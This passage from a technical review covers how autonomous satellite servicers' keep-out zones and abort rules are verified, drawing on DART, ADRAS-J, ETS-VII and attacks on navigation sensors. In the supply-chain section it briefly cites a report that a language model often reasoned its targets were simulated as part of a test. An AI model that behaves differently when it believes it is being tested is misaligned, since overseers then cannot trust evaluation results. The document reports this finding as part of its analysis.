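The final approaches are good evidence that the controller works, but they hardly test the abort rule because the servicer never came close to breaking the limit that triggers it. The team tested the abort in separate runs. They first used a fast, simple simulator to try many starting states and find the worst ones, then ran a detailed simulator around those. This saves a lot of computing, but the fast simulator could miss dangerous states caused by effects it leaves out.

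Vasconcelos and colleagues' description of the campaign doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader cannot turn "every run" into a failure rate.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Let p be the probability that one run breaks a limit. If the runs are independent, the probability that N runs all stay within it is:

(1 − p)ᴺ

For 95% confidence, engineers find the failure rate p at which the chance of N clean runs in a row, (1 − p)^N, equals 0.05. With 100 runs, p is 2.95%. If the true failure rate were higher, 100 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For larger N, p is very close to 3/N.

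| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

ESA limits the probability of unintentional contact to 1 in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit by simulation alone, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one run failed. Hardware tests can't reach such numbers because they run in real time. At 20 minutes each, 30,000 approaches would take more than 13 months without a break. In *Verification and Validation of Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Safety*, a study for ESA, Comellini, Vasconcelos and McHugh (2024) say engineers must compromise between a feasible number of runs and a reliable result.

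Failure injection reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose a thruster fails on 1 approach in 1,000, and a collision follows only if the abort then fails too. To keep the collision risk below 1 in 10,000, the abort has to work at least nine times out of ten. If every run starts with a failed thruster, 29 successful aborts with no failures are enough to support that at 95% confidence. But the figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from other evidence, such as the thruster's test history.

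A fault tree extends this reasoning to the whole vehicle by showing which combinations of faults could lead to a collision. The 2024 study includes one for Start-€, a concept for extending the lives of communications satellites in high orbit. The calculated probability of collision during a one-hour approach was between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000, depending on how often radiation would upset the electronics. ESA's limit lies within that range, so better data on the electronics could matter more here than thousands more simulated approaches.

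**The arithmetic holds only for the conditions the runs sample.** If the simulated target never tumbles faster than 3° a second, 30,000 clean runs provide no statistical evidence about one that tumbles at 5° a second. An error in the simulator is worse because it affects every run, so more runs cannot average it out. NASA flew DART after a flawed preflight simulation.

### CORTEX in simulation and on a table

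CORTEX is a program that plans a servicer's final approach, replans if the servicer strays and aborts if it strays too far. Wijayatunga, Guinane and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomous, End-to-End, Convex-Based Framework for Close-Range Rendezvous...*, tested it with a simulated 500 kg servicer. The keep-out sphere had a radius of 15 m, and the approach corridor extended 10° from its axis. CORTEX planned with stricter limits of 18 m and 5°, and replanned if the servicer broke either one.

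The team ran 100 approaches with small errors and 100 with large ones. No run with small errors needed a new plan. With large errors, 12 runs needed a new plan and 8 ended in an abort. Those 8 aborts are consistent with a true abort rate of about 3.5% to 15% for approaches with large errors.

CORTEX aborts only after the servicer has crossed a real limit, so in these eight cases the servicer violated the limit and then retreated. That can be acceptable if engineers have set the limit far enough out that the servicer can still retreat after crossing it, as they do with ESA's abort corridor. But these cases do not support Wijayatunga and colleagues' conclusion that CORTEX always retreats before entering an unsafe region.

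The published version of CORTEX checks its limits at the end of each 30-second guidance step, so it would fail a requirement to abort within one second. A servicer moving at 10 cm/s can travel 3 m between checks. The simulation also adds random errors to the servicer's position, then uses that same position for the abort check, so the runs never include the dangerous case in which the servicer is outside the corridor but its computer calculates that it is inside.

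The algorithm is supposed to cancel thrust in 5% or 10% of steps. As printed, it cancels it when a random number from a bell curve centred on zero falls below 0.05 or 0.10, which would happen more than half the time. This may only be a misprint, but it shows why reviewers need to check a test program as well as its results.

#### Eighteen runs with real thrusters

The team then floated a test vehicle on a granite table measuring 3 m by 2 m. Real gas thrusters pushed it towards a passive mock-up. In ten ordinary runs, it finished with an average error of about 6 mm in position and 2 mm/s in speed. The other eight runs included deliberate disturbances:

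- Strong thruster and position errors led to two aborts and two recoveries.
- The vehicle recovered both times after 20 seconds without thrust.
- It aborted once after entering the keep-out zone.
- It recovered after someone gave it a small push.

All three aborts worked, but by the same arithmetic as before, that result is compatible with an abort that fails as often as 63% of the time. A small hardware test is much less useful for estimating a failure rate than for checking whether real valves, delays and noise disrupt a program that worked in simulation.

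These runs left out two important parts of a servicer's problem. A motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied the vehicle's position to within a millimetre, so the vehicle did not have to find the target with its own cameras. The runs also could not test whether a retreat would stay safe after the thrusters stopped, because a level table cannot reproduce orbital drift.

### What formal methods add

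Formal methods use mathematics to check every case in a model instead of a sample. They are especially useful for mode logic, the rules that determine when a servicer approaches, holds, aborts or enters safe mode. With 10 modes and 20 yes-or-no warning flags, there are about 10.5 million combinations, and 30,000 random runs would cover less than 0.3% of them even if none repeated. A model checker can examine every combination the rules allow, and if it finds a forbidden one, it lists the steps that lead there. For the abort rule, engineers could use it to search for any route into safe mode that skips the avoidance burn.

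Conflicts between written rules are easy to miss. In NASA's tutorial, an autopilot must switch from its normal mode to a manoeuvre mode when sensor data are bad, and from normal to standby when the pilot takes control. These rules don't specify what happens if the pilot takes control while the data are bad. FRET can check a set of requirements for such conflicts before anyone writes the code.

*Formal Specification And Analysis Of Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Run Time Assurance Requirements* (2021) applies formal analysis to the requirements for run-time assurance. With this approach, the proof that a limit will hold depends mostly on the monitor and backup controller, so a gap in their requirements is especially serious.

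#### Proofs about code, and monitors made from requirements

Engineers can also prove properties of the program itself. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes an autonomous system for grasping debris that was almost complete when verification began. The team wrote 20 requirements in FRET and used them to verify the grasping algorithm with Dafny, a tool that tries to prove that code meets stated conditions for every permitted input. They also used the requirements to generate monitors, small programs that check for violations while the system runs, and ran these in simulation and on the physical rig.

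One of the 20 requirements was that the servicer's position must not equal the target's. Read literally, this allows the two positions to be a millimetre apart. A monitor generated from it could work perfectly and still miss a collision, unless another requirement covered the vehicles' sizes.

A tool that generates monitors can introduce errors. NASA uses one called Copilot for experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers. An engineer writes a short description of the monitor, and Copilot turns it into C code. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) built a second tool that tries to prove that the code matches the description. To match, the two must raise the same alarms with the same data at every step, for any sequence of inputs.

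The second tool found several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have since fixed. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. If a servicer's monitor used the sign of the closing speed to detect an approach, that bug could have made a stationary servicer appear to be moving.

Scott and colleagues separate the question of whether code matches its description from whether the description is right. Their example is a thermostat that averages its last five readings to smooth out noise. If an abort monitor did this with one reading a second, its average would lag about two seconds behind a servicer drifting at constant speed. A proof that the code matches the description would still succeed, because both would have the same lag.

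A proof about a model, like the proof behind a barrier filter, covers states that no tester would think to try, but it applies to the vehicle only if the vehicle behaves like the model. Engineers can therefore test the proof's assumptions on the vehicle itself, where the results include effects that the modeller forgot, although they can test only a few states. If the proof assumes at least 90% of the planned thrust, for example, they can measure the thrust with low supply pressure and cold valves.

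### Why cameras are the hardest part

Thirteen numbers are enough to describe a docking spacecraft's motion, but a modest black-and-white image contains a million pixels, whose values change with the angle of the Sun, the Earth in the background and the condition of the target's surfaces. Nobody can write a short formula that describes every image in which a navigation program should find the target.

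Large simulation campaigns often omit images. Comellini and colleagues (2023) allow engineers to replace the image-processing software with a simpler model of its errors, provided they have studied its normal and worst cases separately. This makes thousands of runs practical, but the results depend on the error model. For example, a reflection might shift the position estimate 50 cm to the left for a whole minute. A model whose errors vary randomly around zero is very unlikely to reproduce that shift, so the campaign would not test whether it could cause the servicer to leave the abort corridor unnoticed.

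Synthetic images only partly solve this problem. The 2024 study found several European programs that can generate them, but little information on how closely the results match images taken in flight. It suggests a mission to collect real images. Thermal cameras are even harder to validate. Testing with real cameras on a robotic rig helps, and image-processing software usually needs recalibrating when it first receives their images. But even a good rig cannot reproduce every aspect of light in space.

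Vasconcelos and colleagues tested ClearSpace-1's navigation with synthetic images and an optical bench that held a mock-up of the target. The navigation coped with changes in lighting and with the Earth in view. For the current mission, the planned rehearsals near PROBA-1 could provide evidence that these tests cannot, because the cameras will view the actual satellite before the servicer tries to capture it.

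### Who checks the evidence?

Much of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the mission. The account of the ClearSpace-1 campaign, for example, comes from employees of ClearSpace, of ESA, which funds the mission, and of Deimos, an engineering company that works on the mission's navigation and control. Their knowledge of the design helps them find weak points, but they may also share its assumptions.

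ESA has tried to make such evidence easier for others to judge. The 2024 study assigned a verification method to each requirement, with different methods for cooperative and non-cooperative targets where necessary. By June 2023, ESA had also drafted a handbook on verifying compliance with its guidelines. The study still lists a common method for calculating the probability of collision as future work, and until one exists, two companies could report different risks for the same approach.

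Outside checks vary with the mission. NASA has a facility in West Virginia that independently verifies important mission software. A customer such as ESA can question the evidence at design reviews, and a licensing authority can do so before launch. ISO (2022) allows several ways to show compliance with its servicing standard, including certification, so meeting the standard doesn't necessarily mean an outside team has repeated the tests.

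An independent team that reruns the designers' simulator can catch mistakes in the settings, but it will repeat any error in the simulator's physics. A second simulator, built separately from the same requirements, costs more. But if the two disagree about whether an abort keeps the servicer clear of the target, engineers learn before launch that at least one simulator is wrong.

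## What have flights and accidents shown about these limits?

A second, separately built simulator might have saved NASA's DART spacecraft. DART launched on 15 April 2005 to meet a small communications satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground. It was supposed to spend 24 hours approaching the satellite, holding position and backing away, but it hit the satellite after less than 11 hours. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, a public summary of an investigation whose full report NASA withheld, traces the collision to navigation errors that also disabled the collision-avoidance software.

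### From a speed error to a collision

DART carried two GPS receivers and MUBLCOM carried one. DART's computer predicted where the craft should be, compared the prediction with the measurements, and moved its estimate part of the way towards them. In simplified form:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the gain. If the prediction and the measurement are 100 m apart, a gain of 0.5 moves the estimate by 50 m, and a gain of 0.1 moves it by 10 m. A low gain smooths out noise, but the estimate recovers slowly from a bad start. On DART, events unfolded like this:

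1. The estimated and measured positions drifted too far apart, so the software reset itself. It threw away its estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings.
2. That receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so the new estimate began to drift too. Left uncorrected, an error of that size adds up to 108 m in three minutes.
3. The gain was too low to pull the estimate back, and the software reset itself again. This happened about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.
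4. The thrusters kept correcting errors that existed only in the estimate, which used up nitrogen propellant.
5. Closer in, a laser sensor began to measure the direction to MUBLCOM. To switch on its distance measurements, DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere 200 m behind the satellite. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 m, and DART missed it by less than 2 m.
6. With an accurate direction and a wrong distance, DART lined itself up with MUBLCOM and kept going.
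7. The collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact. It used the same faulty position and speed as the guidance software, and it failed to prevent the collision.

DART needed accurate navigation to reach the sphere, but could get it only after arriving there. Missing the sphere didn't stop the approach. DART's software came largely from the Pegasus rocket and consisted mainly of fixed commands in a timed sequence, which works for a launch but left DART with no good response to a missed step. Under the plan for ClearSpace-1, the servicer returns to its holding point unless it gets both a good fix on its target and a command to continue.

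DART also could not receive commands, because its designers thought a command link would not suit a demonstration of autonomy. (AstroForge plans to fly Autonomy-1 without commands too.) Ground operators noticed a navigation problem before the close approach began, then watched DART use far too much propellant. The first eight hours had gone largely to plan, so with a command link the operators might have had up to three hours to prevent the collision by ordering a retreat. The link would have been much less useful in the last 83 seconds.

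DART began its planned departure almost four minutes after the impact, when its software calculated that the nitrogen propellant had reached its lower limit. Running short of propellant therefore did not cause the crash. About 30% of the nitrogen was still in the tank, but the software had overestimated how fast the thrusters were using it. The impact pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit, and the satellite returned to service after an automatic reset.

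### What a boundary check would have reported

At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s. Its navigation software put it 130 m from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 m/s. Suppose a safety filter had been guarding a keep-out zone with a radius of 20 m, using the braking formula for thrusters that can slow the craft by 0.02 m/s each second:

| Check | Result from the estimated values | Actual situation |
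|---|---|---|
| Distance from the zone | 110 m outside | Inside, touching the satellite |
| Closing speed | None: moving away at 0.3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Distance left after an emergency stop | 110 m | None |

Every check passes, and would still pass with a larger or differently shaped zone as long as its edge lay within 130 m of the satellite. A margin for speed errors would not have been enough either, because the estimated distance was also wrong. The estimated speed was off by 1.8 m/s. A filter that allowed for an error of 2 m/s would have used a possible closing speed of 1.7 m/s, from which DART would need 72 m to stop, and would still have calculated 38 m to spare.

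The avoidance system did activate, so some value must have crossed a threshold earlier, but NASA's summary doesn't identify which value. If DART was already closing at 1.5 m/s when the system activated, it was about 125 m away, and braking at 0.009 m/s² would have stopped it in time. For a 362 kg craft (SpaceNews, 2006), that requires little more than 3 newtons. By the time of the impact, the estimated motion matched a successful retreat, so it would not have triggered any other response from the software.

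NASA's investigators recommended that similar spacecraft in future detect an impending collision with equipment completely independent of their main navigation sensors. Even a simple rangefinder could have exposed DART's error. DART was closing at 1.5 m/s, so the measured distance would have fallen by 15 m in ten seconds, while the navigation software predicted a 3 m increase. An independent sensor can also be wrong and cause the servicer to abandon a good approach. That is usually acceptable if the retreat is safe and the servicer has enough propellant to try again.

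DART's laser sensor was pointing at MUBLCOM and was designed to measure range and attitude at distances within 200 m, but the software never started those measurements because DART had missed the sphere. A second sensor is therefore independent only if the software that activates it does not rely on the first.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the flight, engineers tested DART's software against a simulated GPS receiver that measured speed perfectly. They didn't model the real receiver's speed error because most of the team thought the software ignored the receiver's speed reading. It had done so until someone changed the reset logic, after which every reset fed the reading straight into the software's estimate. The change was poorly documented, so the people testing the receiver didn't know that its speed error now mattered. A fix for the error was never installed.

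The low gain came from a different mistake. Engineers had left a unit conversion out of one of the simulation's models and found the error only after most of the tests with real hardware. In simulations with the corrected model, a lower gain seemed to improve the close approach, so they lowered it. Launch was near, and they did not test the new setting properly. When investigators reran the preflight test data with the original gain, the estimate recovered and the repeated resets stopped.

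Some of the missing information was available elsewhere. Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told SpaceNews that US export rules made it hard for the builder, Orbital Sciences, to talk freely with the British company that supplied the receiver. He also said the designers ignored advice from experts they were paying.

Croomes concluded that the mission "almost worked", since removing any one of several errors would have prevented the failure. The evidence supports this for at least two of the errors, the gain and the size of the sphere. But it's not very reassuring, because each error looked harmless to the people who could have fixed it. For example, the design was supposed to tolerate a speed error of 2 m/s, so a receiver that was off by 0.6 m/s seemed good enough.

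The usual analysis of failed parts can miss faults in parts that are still running. DART's team had examined what would happen if a navigation component stopped working altogether, but not if it kept working badly. A craft with a spare for every part can still be vulnerable to a receiver that responds but gives slightly wrong readings.

### ADRAS-J's three aborts

ADRAS-J also had trouble near its target in 2024, but it retreated each time. Besides the aborts at 50 m and 15 m, there was another in between. Astroscale's *商業デブリ除去実証（CRD2）フェーズⅠ（ミッション名：ADRAS-J）の契約完了に関するお知らせ* (2025), a notice to investors, lists all three:

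| Date in 2024 | What ADRAS-J was doing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | First flight around the stage, at 50 m | Completed the full circle on 15 July |
| 17 July | First final approach, after reaching about 20 m | Flew around the stage again on 13 August |
| 30 November | Second final approach, about 15 m below the planned capture point | Made no closer approach |

The middle abort, in July, is easy to overlook because Astroscale's English announcement of December 2024 describes that approach only as "successfully reaching 20 meters". DRONE.jp's Japanese report on the announcement includes the abort in its timeline.

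All three events show that the onboard software could detect a problem, choose a burn and carry it out near a real piece of debris. The choice matters because, according to Astroscale, ADRAS-J had several kinds of abort for different positions and directions of travel. The June abort is the best evidence that the craft could recover, since ADRAS-J returned less than four weeks later and finished the same manoeuvre.

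They are weaker evidence about whether the software detects danger correctly. ADRAS-J may have been turning out of control and would have hit the stage, or its software may have misread a harmless wobble. Either would produce an abort and a safe retreat. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the attitude measurements, the threshold that triggered the abort and the path the craft would otherwise have followed.

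The aborts also don't show that ADRAS-J would have survived DART's problem. In June and November, the software detected an anomaly in relative attitude, so at least one of its readings looked wrong, while DART's readings had looked fine. ADRAS-J used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to fly around the stage, but Astroscale hasn't said whether the abort software relied on lidar data.

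In November, ADRAS-J's position below its target gave it some protection even without an abort. If all its thrusters had stopped while it was holding still 15 m below the target, it would have drifted away, reaching a point about 24 m below the target and 4 m ahead of it after ten minutes. The abort was therefore most useful in case the craft kept thrusting in the wrong direction.

#### What caused them?

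In July 2024, Astroscale announced that it had identified the cause of the first anomaly, but did not name it. The rocket stage itself is unlikely to have been the cause, since Astroscale's chief executive described it as "almost static", according to SpaceNews. The cause of the November abort was still under investigation that December. The investor notice of February 2025 gives no cause for any of the three. Astroscale (2026) praises the team's response to an abort in its statement on the end of the mission, but gives no causes either.

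Everything public about the aborts comes from Astroscale, the company that built and flew the spacecraft. Engineers at Japan's space agency JAXA, the customer, analysed some of the long-range navigation data with Astroscale, but *Advancing Active Debris Removal*, by Yamamoto, Okamoto and colleagues, describes the November abort in almost the same words as Astroscale's announcement and leaves out the other two.

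Astroscale had reasons to present the aborts favorably. Its shares began trading in Tokyo two weeks before the first abort, which it announced almost three weeks later. JAXA paid a fixed price in stages, and at least a quarter of it depended on the flight, as 稲場 and 山元 (2024) explain in *商業デブリ除去実証（CRD2）の実施状況について*. Astroscale's investor notice describes each abort as proof that the collision-avoidance function works. That description is fair but incomplete, because the servicer also couldn't complete the approaches it aborted.

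JAXA made this trade-off deliberately in its contract, which left Astroscale free to choose its own reliability standards but imposed safety rules under which no single failure may cause a collision. As far as outsiders can tell, ADRAS-J met that requirement in flight. Its successor, ADRAS-J2, is planned for launch in the 2027 fiscal year. It has to capture the same rocket stage, so it must get closer than ADRAS-J did on either of its final approaches.

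### Earlier accidents and near misses

#### Progress and Mir, 1997

On 25 June 1997 an uncrewed Progress cargo craft struck the Russian space station Mir. Vasily Tsibliyev, a cosmonaut aboard Mir, was steering it by remote control as a test, with its automatic docking radar switched off. He had to judge its distance and speed mainly from the craft's television picture. Progress came in too fast and punctured a module, and the crew had to seal off part of the station. Goggin and Spencer mention the collision in their list of rendezvous failures.

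Replacing faulty software with a human pilot may not solve the problem. Tsibliyev was in much the same position as DART's computer, because the picture he used for steering was also his main evidence of whether to stop. A direct range measurement would probably have helped him more than extra skill.

#### ETS-VII, 1997 to 1999

The Japanese satellite ETS-VII consisted of a 2.5-tonne servicer and a 0.4-tonne target that the servicer could release and catch again. They first separated and docked automatically on 7 July 1998, from a distance of 2 m. The second attempt began on 7 August and took almost three weeks.

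*Result of Rendezvous Docking Experiment of ETS VII* (Kawano, Mokuno and colleagues, 2002) describes an approach in which the servicer's thrusters began to misfire and it could no longer point accurately. The onboard computer responded with a "disable abort", which stopped steering and let the craft coast. This was safe because the servicer was on a path that would not hit the target even without thrust. Within 30 m, no such path led to docking, so an abort there would have needed an avoidance burn. Planners scheduled that final stretch for times when ground crews could watch.

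The engineers tried a slower approach with more time between thruster pulses, but the fault came back. They then rewrote the onboard software to fire the thrusters less often and to let operators pause the approach until the fault cleared. The servicer docked on 27 August. In October 1999 the thrusters failed again, at about 35 m. By then operators had prepared a better response, a command that shifted the work to the healthy thrusters. They sent it, and the servicer docked.

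Passive safety gave the engineers time here, and the command link let them use it. But the target had only enough nitrogen to hold its attitude for a few weeks, according to *ETS-VII* (Oda, 2001).

Oda also describes an earlier failure, a few days after launch, in which the protective software made things worse. Noise in the gyroscope data looked like a rapid turn, so the software switched from reaction wheels to thrusters. Its designers had built it to handle one fault at a time, and after finding one it ran only simplified checks. Both sensors that located the Earth then switched off, and the simplified checks did not detect this. The attitude software treated the invalid data as a large pointing error and fired the thrusters, which set the satellite spinning at a few turns a minute.

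Japanese ground stations would have had no contact with the satellite for more than half a day. Other space agencies helped restore a link within three hours, and the satellite was working normally about six hours after the accident. The two craft were still joined, so the spin endangered only the mission. If the satellite had been near a separate target, the same sequence could have caused a collision.

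#### Nauka, 2021

A vehicle can also become dangerous after docking. On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, its thrusters fired and turned the station about one and a half times, while thrusters on another module and a docked Progress craft fired to counter the rotation. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a software failure that had triggered a command to pull away from the station.

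Corridors and keep-out zones offer no protection once a vehicle is supposed to be touching its target. The danger then depends on whether its thrusters can still fire. Closing the propellant valves after docking would remove the danger for a module that will stay attached. A servicer that has to move the satellite it has caught can't keep its valves closed for long, so it needs separate limits on thrust and turning rate while the two craft are joined.

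### Servicing flights in 2026

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Bets on On-Orbit Satellite Servicing with 4 Missions in 2026* previewed four American missions planned for 2026. By early December, two servicers had run into serious trouble before reaching a target.

Neither Katalyst's Link nor Starfish Space's Otter 24C got close enough to test a keep-out zone. After Link went into a spin, NASA cancelled its capture of the Swift telescope but kept the rendezvous as a test, and The Space Review reported that Link was raising its orbit to get closer. Otter 24C was lost to an error in its own fault protection. Both craft failed in basic functions that every keep-out zone depends on. A servicer has to control its attitude to stay in a corridor, and it needs propellant to abort.

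A third servicer, Northrop Grumman's Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched on 21 July with two robot arms, NASA reports. It is meant to inspect and upgrade satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Its launch does not yet show how well its limits work. Two US Space Force demonstrations, including one of refuelling, have slipped from late 2026 to early 2027, according to Aerospace America.

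### Why these flights can't give a failure rate

ADRAS-J has the most detailed public record of close work near debris. It made three observations of a rocket stage from a fixed point, four flights around it and two final approaches. Three of these nine operations ended in an abort and none in a collision. By the calculation engineers use for simulated runs, nine operations without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 28%, far above ESA's limit of 1 in 10,000 for unintentional contact. The true abort rate could be from about 7% to 70%.

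Even those ranges treat the nine operations as repetitions of the same task, but their planned distances differed. Only one of the seven operations planned for about 50 m ended in an abort, while both attempts to go closer did. Engineers also learn between attempts, as they did on ETS-VII, so a vehicle may have different software when it tries again after a failure.

Including other missions adds more flights but makes them harder to compare. Cargo craft have docked with space stations hundreds of times, mostly with targets that helped them navigate and crews who were watching. A servicer near a dead satellite has no help from its target and no crew watching. Military flights might be a closer match, but Yamamoto and colleagues point out that their detailed results are mostly secret. Outsiders don't know how many approaches these flights made or how many went wrong.

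This makes it hard to use Goggin and Spencer's method to calculate the risk of the next mission. Engineers can work out from the planned path how likely a fault is to end in a collision, but they also need the probability of the fault itself, and there have been too few servicing flights to estimate it from.

A single flight can still disprove an assumption. DART's collision showed that a safeguard can fail together with the guidance it is supposed to check. Simulations that assumed a perfect receiver would not have revealed this, however many were run. The table lists the limit involved in each event and what that limit depended on.

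| Event | Limit | Sensor or data behind it | What intervened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at Mir, 1997 | Safe distance and closing speed | Television picture | The pilot, too late | Collision; crew sealed off a module |
| ETS-VII, August 1998 | Pointing accuracy during approach | Onboard attitude data | Automatic stop to steering | Coasted clear; docked on 27 August |
| ETS-VII, October 1999 | Pointing accuracy at about 35 m | Onboard attitude data | Ground command to use other thrusters | Docked |
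| DART, 2005 | Safe distance and closing speed | Same navigation estimate as the guidance | Avoidance system, without effect | Collision |
| Nauka, 2021 | No thrust while docked | Software's commands, not a sensor | Thrusters on other craft | Station turned, then recovered |
| ADRAS-J, June 2024 | Relative attitude at 50 m | Lidar for navigation; abort data not public | Automatic abort | Retreated; later completed the circle |
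| ADRAS-J, July 2024 | Not public | Not public | Automatic abort | Retreated from about 20 m |
| ADRAS-J, November 2024 | Relative attitude at 15 m | Not public | Automatic abort | Retreated before the capture point |
| Link, 2026 | Propellant needed to lift Swift | Not public | Ground controllers | Spin stopped; capture cancelled |
| Otter 24C, 2026 | Fault protection | Not public | Faulty protection switched off the radio | Spacecraft lost |

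## Which kinds of misbehaviour do these limits not stop?

DART and Otter 24C had problems because a safeguard failed. A servicer can also cause harm when every safeguard works as designed, if the limits don't cover that kind of harm or rely on false data.

### Harm inside the permitted region

The onboard software centres the keep-out zone on whatever object the servicer is tracking. If that is the wrong satellite, the zone, the corridor and the abort limits all move to it. Satellites of the same model look alike and may fly close together after launch. The public orbit catalogue has also mixed up ADRAS-J and its rocket stage. The best protection is to confirm the target's identity from its orbit and images before the servicer enters the approach zone.

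The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit US research organisation, publishes SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. The organisation recommends that both the target satellite and its ground station authorise a servicer before work begins. A working satellite can then refuse to cooperate with an unauthorised vehicle. A dead satellite cannot authorise anything, and the organisation notes that the check does not by itself keep an unauthorised vehicle from coming close.

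A servicer in a permitted position can still damage its target with exhaust, which dirties solar panels and pushes on them. Suppose 1% of the force from a 7-newton thruster lands on a panel 2 m from the target's centre of mass. If the target has a moment of inertia (resistance to turning) of 100 kg m², a ten-second burn sets it rotating at about 0.8° a second, and the servicer has to capture a tumbling satellite. Designers can block certain thrusters from firing within a set range of the target, provided the others can still brake the vehicle.

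Position limits also don't stop a spacecraft from wasting propellant. A servicer that hovers 100 m below its target at an altitude of 600 km uses about 30 m/s of velocity change a day. For a 300 kg craft with an exhaust velocity of 2.2 km/s, that takes about 4 kg of propellant. If a badly set goal rewarded a steady view of the target, the servicer could use up a 9 kg disposal reserve in just over two days. A propellant budget for each phase would stop this much sooner than a single limit for the whole mission.

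A limit on a servicer's position does not control where its camera points, so a servicer that is allowed to fly around its target could also photograph a neighbouring satellite without permission. Operators can't switch the camera off if the servicer navigates with it, but they can restrict where it points or block the transmission of images that show anything except the target.

A servicer that is allowed to touch a satellite may be able to damage or remove parts of it by mistake with its robot arm. No Starch Press' *Spacecraft Hackers Handbook* notes that some anti-satellite systems use such arms to do this deliberately. Limits on joint torque give only partial protection, because the servicer's body also carries momentum. If a 300 kg servicer drifts in at 5 cm/s behind a straight, stiff arm and stops within 1 cm against a much heavier satellite, the average force is about 38 newtons, even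 with the arm's motors off. A force sensor at the wrist can detect this, but freezing the arm may be the wrong response while the body is still moving. The arm may need to give way while the thrusters slow the servicer.

### False inputs

#### Satellite navigation

Jamming drowns out navigation signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Jamming from the ground already reaches low orbit. Pultarova (2026), in *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'*, reports measurements by Pulsar-0, an experimental satellite orbiting 500 km up. In the worst areas, GPS signals fell from the usual 40 decibels to as little as 10, a thousandfold drop. Pulsar-0 found some disruption from France to the borders of Pakistan.

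A researcher quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS Jamming Extends to Low-Earth Orbit as Pentagon Races to Bolster Constellation* says the GPS interference lasts a few minutes at a time as small satellites pass over Ukraine. A servicer can handle an obvious loss of signal by coasting on a passively safe path, and planners can avoid scheduling important burns over affected regions.

Spoofing is harder to handle because the position estimate may look normal. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a way to find the transmitter. A satellite recorded test signals sent from a known ground station on a separate frequency band, and the team located the station from how its distance from the satellite changed during a single pass. This could help authorities shut down a spoofer, but it doesn't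 give the servicer its own position. Near its target, a servicer is better protected if it measures the distance directly with lidar or a camera.

#### Altered images

Altered camera images can also mislead a spacecraft's navigation software. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024) summarises experiments at City, University of London, on a neural network that estimated a target's position and attitude from single images. On ordinary synthetic images, its average errors were about 49 cm in position and 0.68° in attitude. When the team made small, calculated changes to the images and continued them at close range, the simulated servicer usually failed to reach its intended position.

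The researchers also built a detector that measures how much each part of an image contributed to the estimate. A second network then classifies that pattern as normal or abnormal.

| Test | Detector's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images, altered digitally | 99.21% |
| Laboratory camera images, altered digitally | 96.29% |
| Laboratory mock-up, altered by projected light | 80% |

The last row is the most worrying because accuracy fell most when the changes came from light in the real scene. The detector may also raise false alarms, which these figures do not separate from missed attacks. If it wrongly flagged 1% of normal images, a 20-minute approach with one image a second would produce about 12 false alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of them, but not those caused by a shadow that lasts a minute.

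A defence also has to respond to the attacks it detects, but the team did not study in detail what a servicer should do after an alarm. Ziwei Wang, who led the work, says in City St George's' *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course* that the main aim is to reduce an attack's effect on guidance and control.

One way to do that is to make the estimate easier to check. *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations* (Khalil, Wang and Aouf, 2026) uses a network only to find known points on the target, such as corners. A conventional program then calculates position and attitude from the points and discards any that don't fit the target's shape. In simulated dockings, position errors stayed below 0.30%, or 9 cm at a range of 30 m, and attitude errors below 1.14°. Those figures measure accuracy in varied lighting,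 not resistance to attack. If false features shifted most of the points in a consistent way, the program might discard the correct ones.

#### False data from inside the spacecraft

A false reading can also come from a part the builder bought. In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) put a component from a rogue supplier into NASA's simulator for small satellites. The component passed the integration tests and only afterwards began replacing the readings of the star tracker, a camera that determines a spacecraft's orientation from the stars. The simulated ground station accepted the false data, and nothing in its logs showed where the data had come from.

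The attack assumed an insider at a supplier with detailed knowledge of the satellite, and Vanlyssel and colleagues did not try it on flight hardware. But the result weakens any argument that a component is safe because it behaved well in tests, since this one was designed to behave well until the tests were over. A related problem affects capable language models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an October report for the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated as part of the test. Such reasoning makes behaviour in a sandbox weaker evidence of behaviour outside it. The report did not cover spacecraft controllers.

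Vanlyssel and colleagues suggest requiring each onboard message to carry proof of its sender, which would stop one component from sending messages under another's identity. But an altered star tracker could still send false readings with valid proof. Comparing its readings with those of other sensors can reveal this. If the star tracker reports a 5° turn and the gyroscopes report none, at least one of them is wrong. A very slow drift in the star tracker's readings could still be mistaken for ordinary gyroscope error.

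### Limits that somebody changes

The simplest way to defeat a keep-out zone is to shrink it. An operator who means to upload a radius of 200 m might type 20 m by mistake. The safety filter would then correctly enforce the 20 m zone and record no violation.

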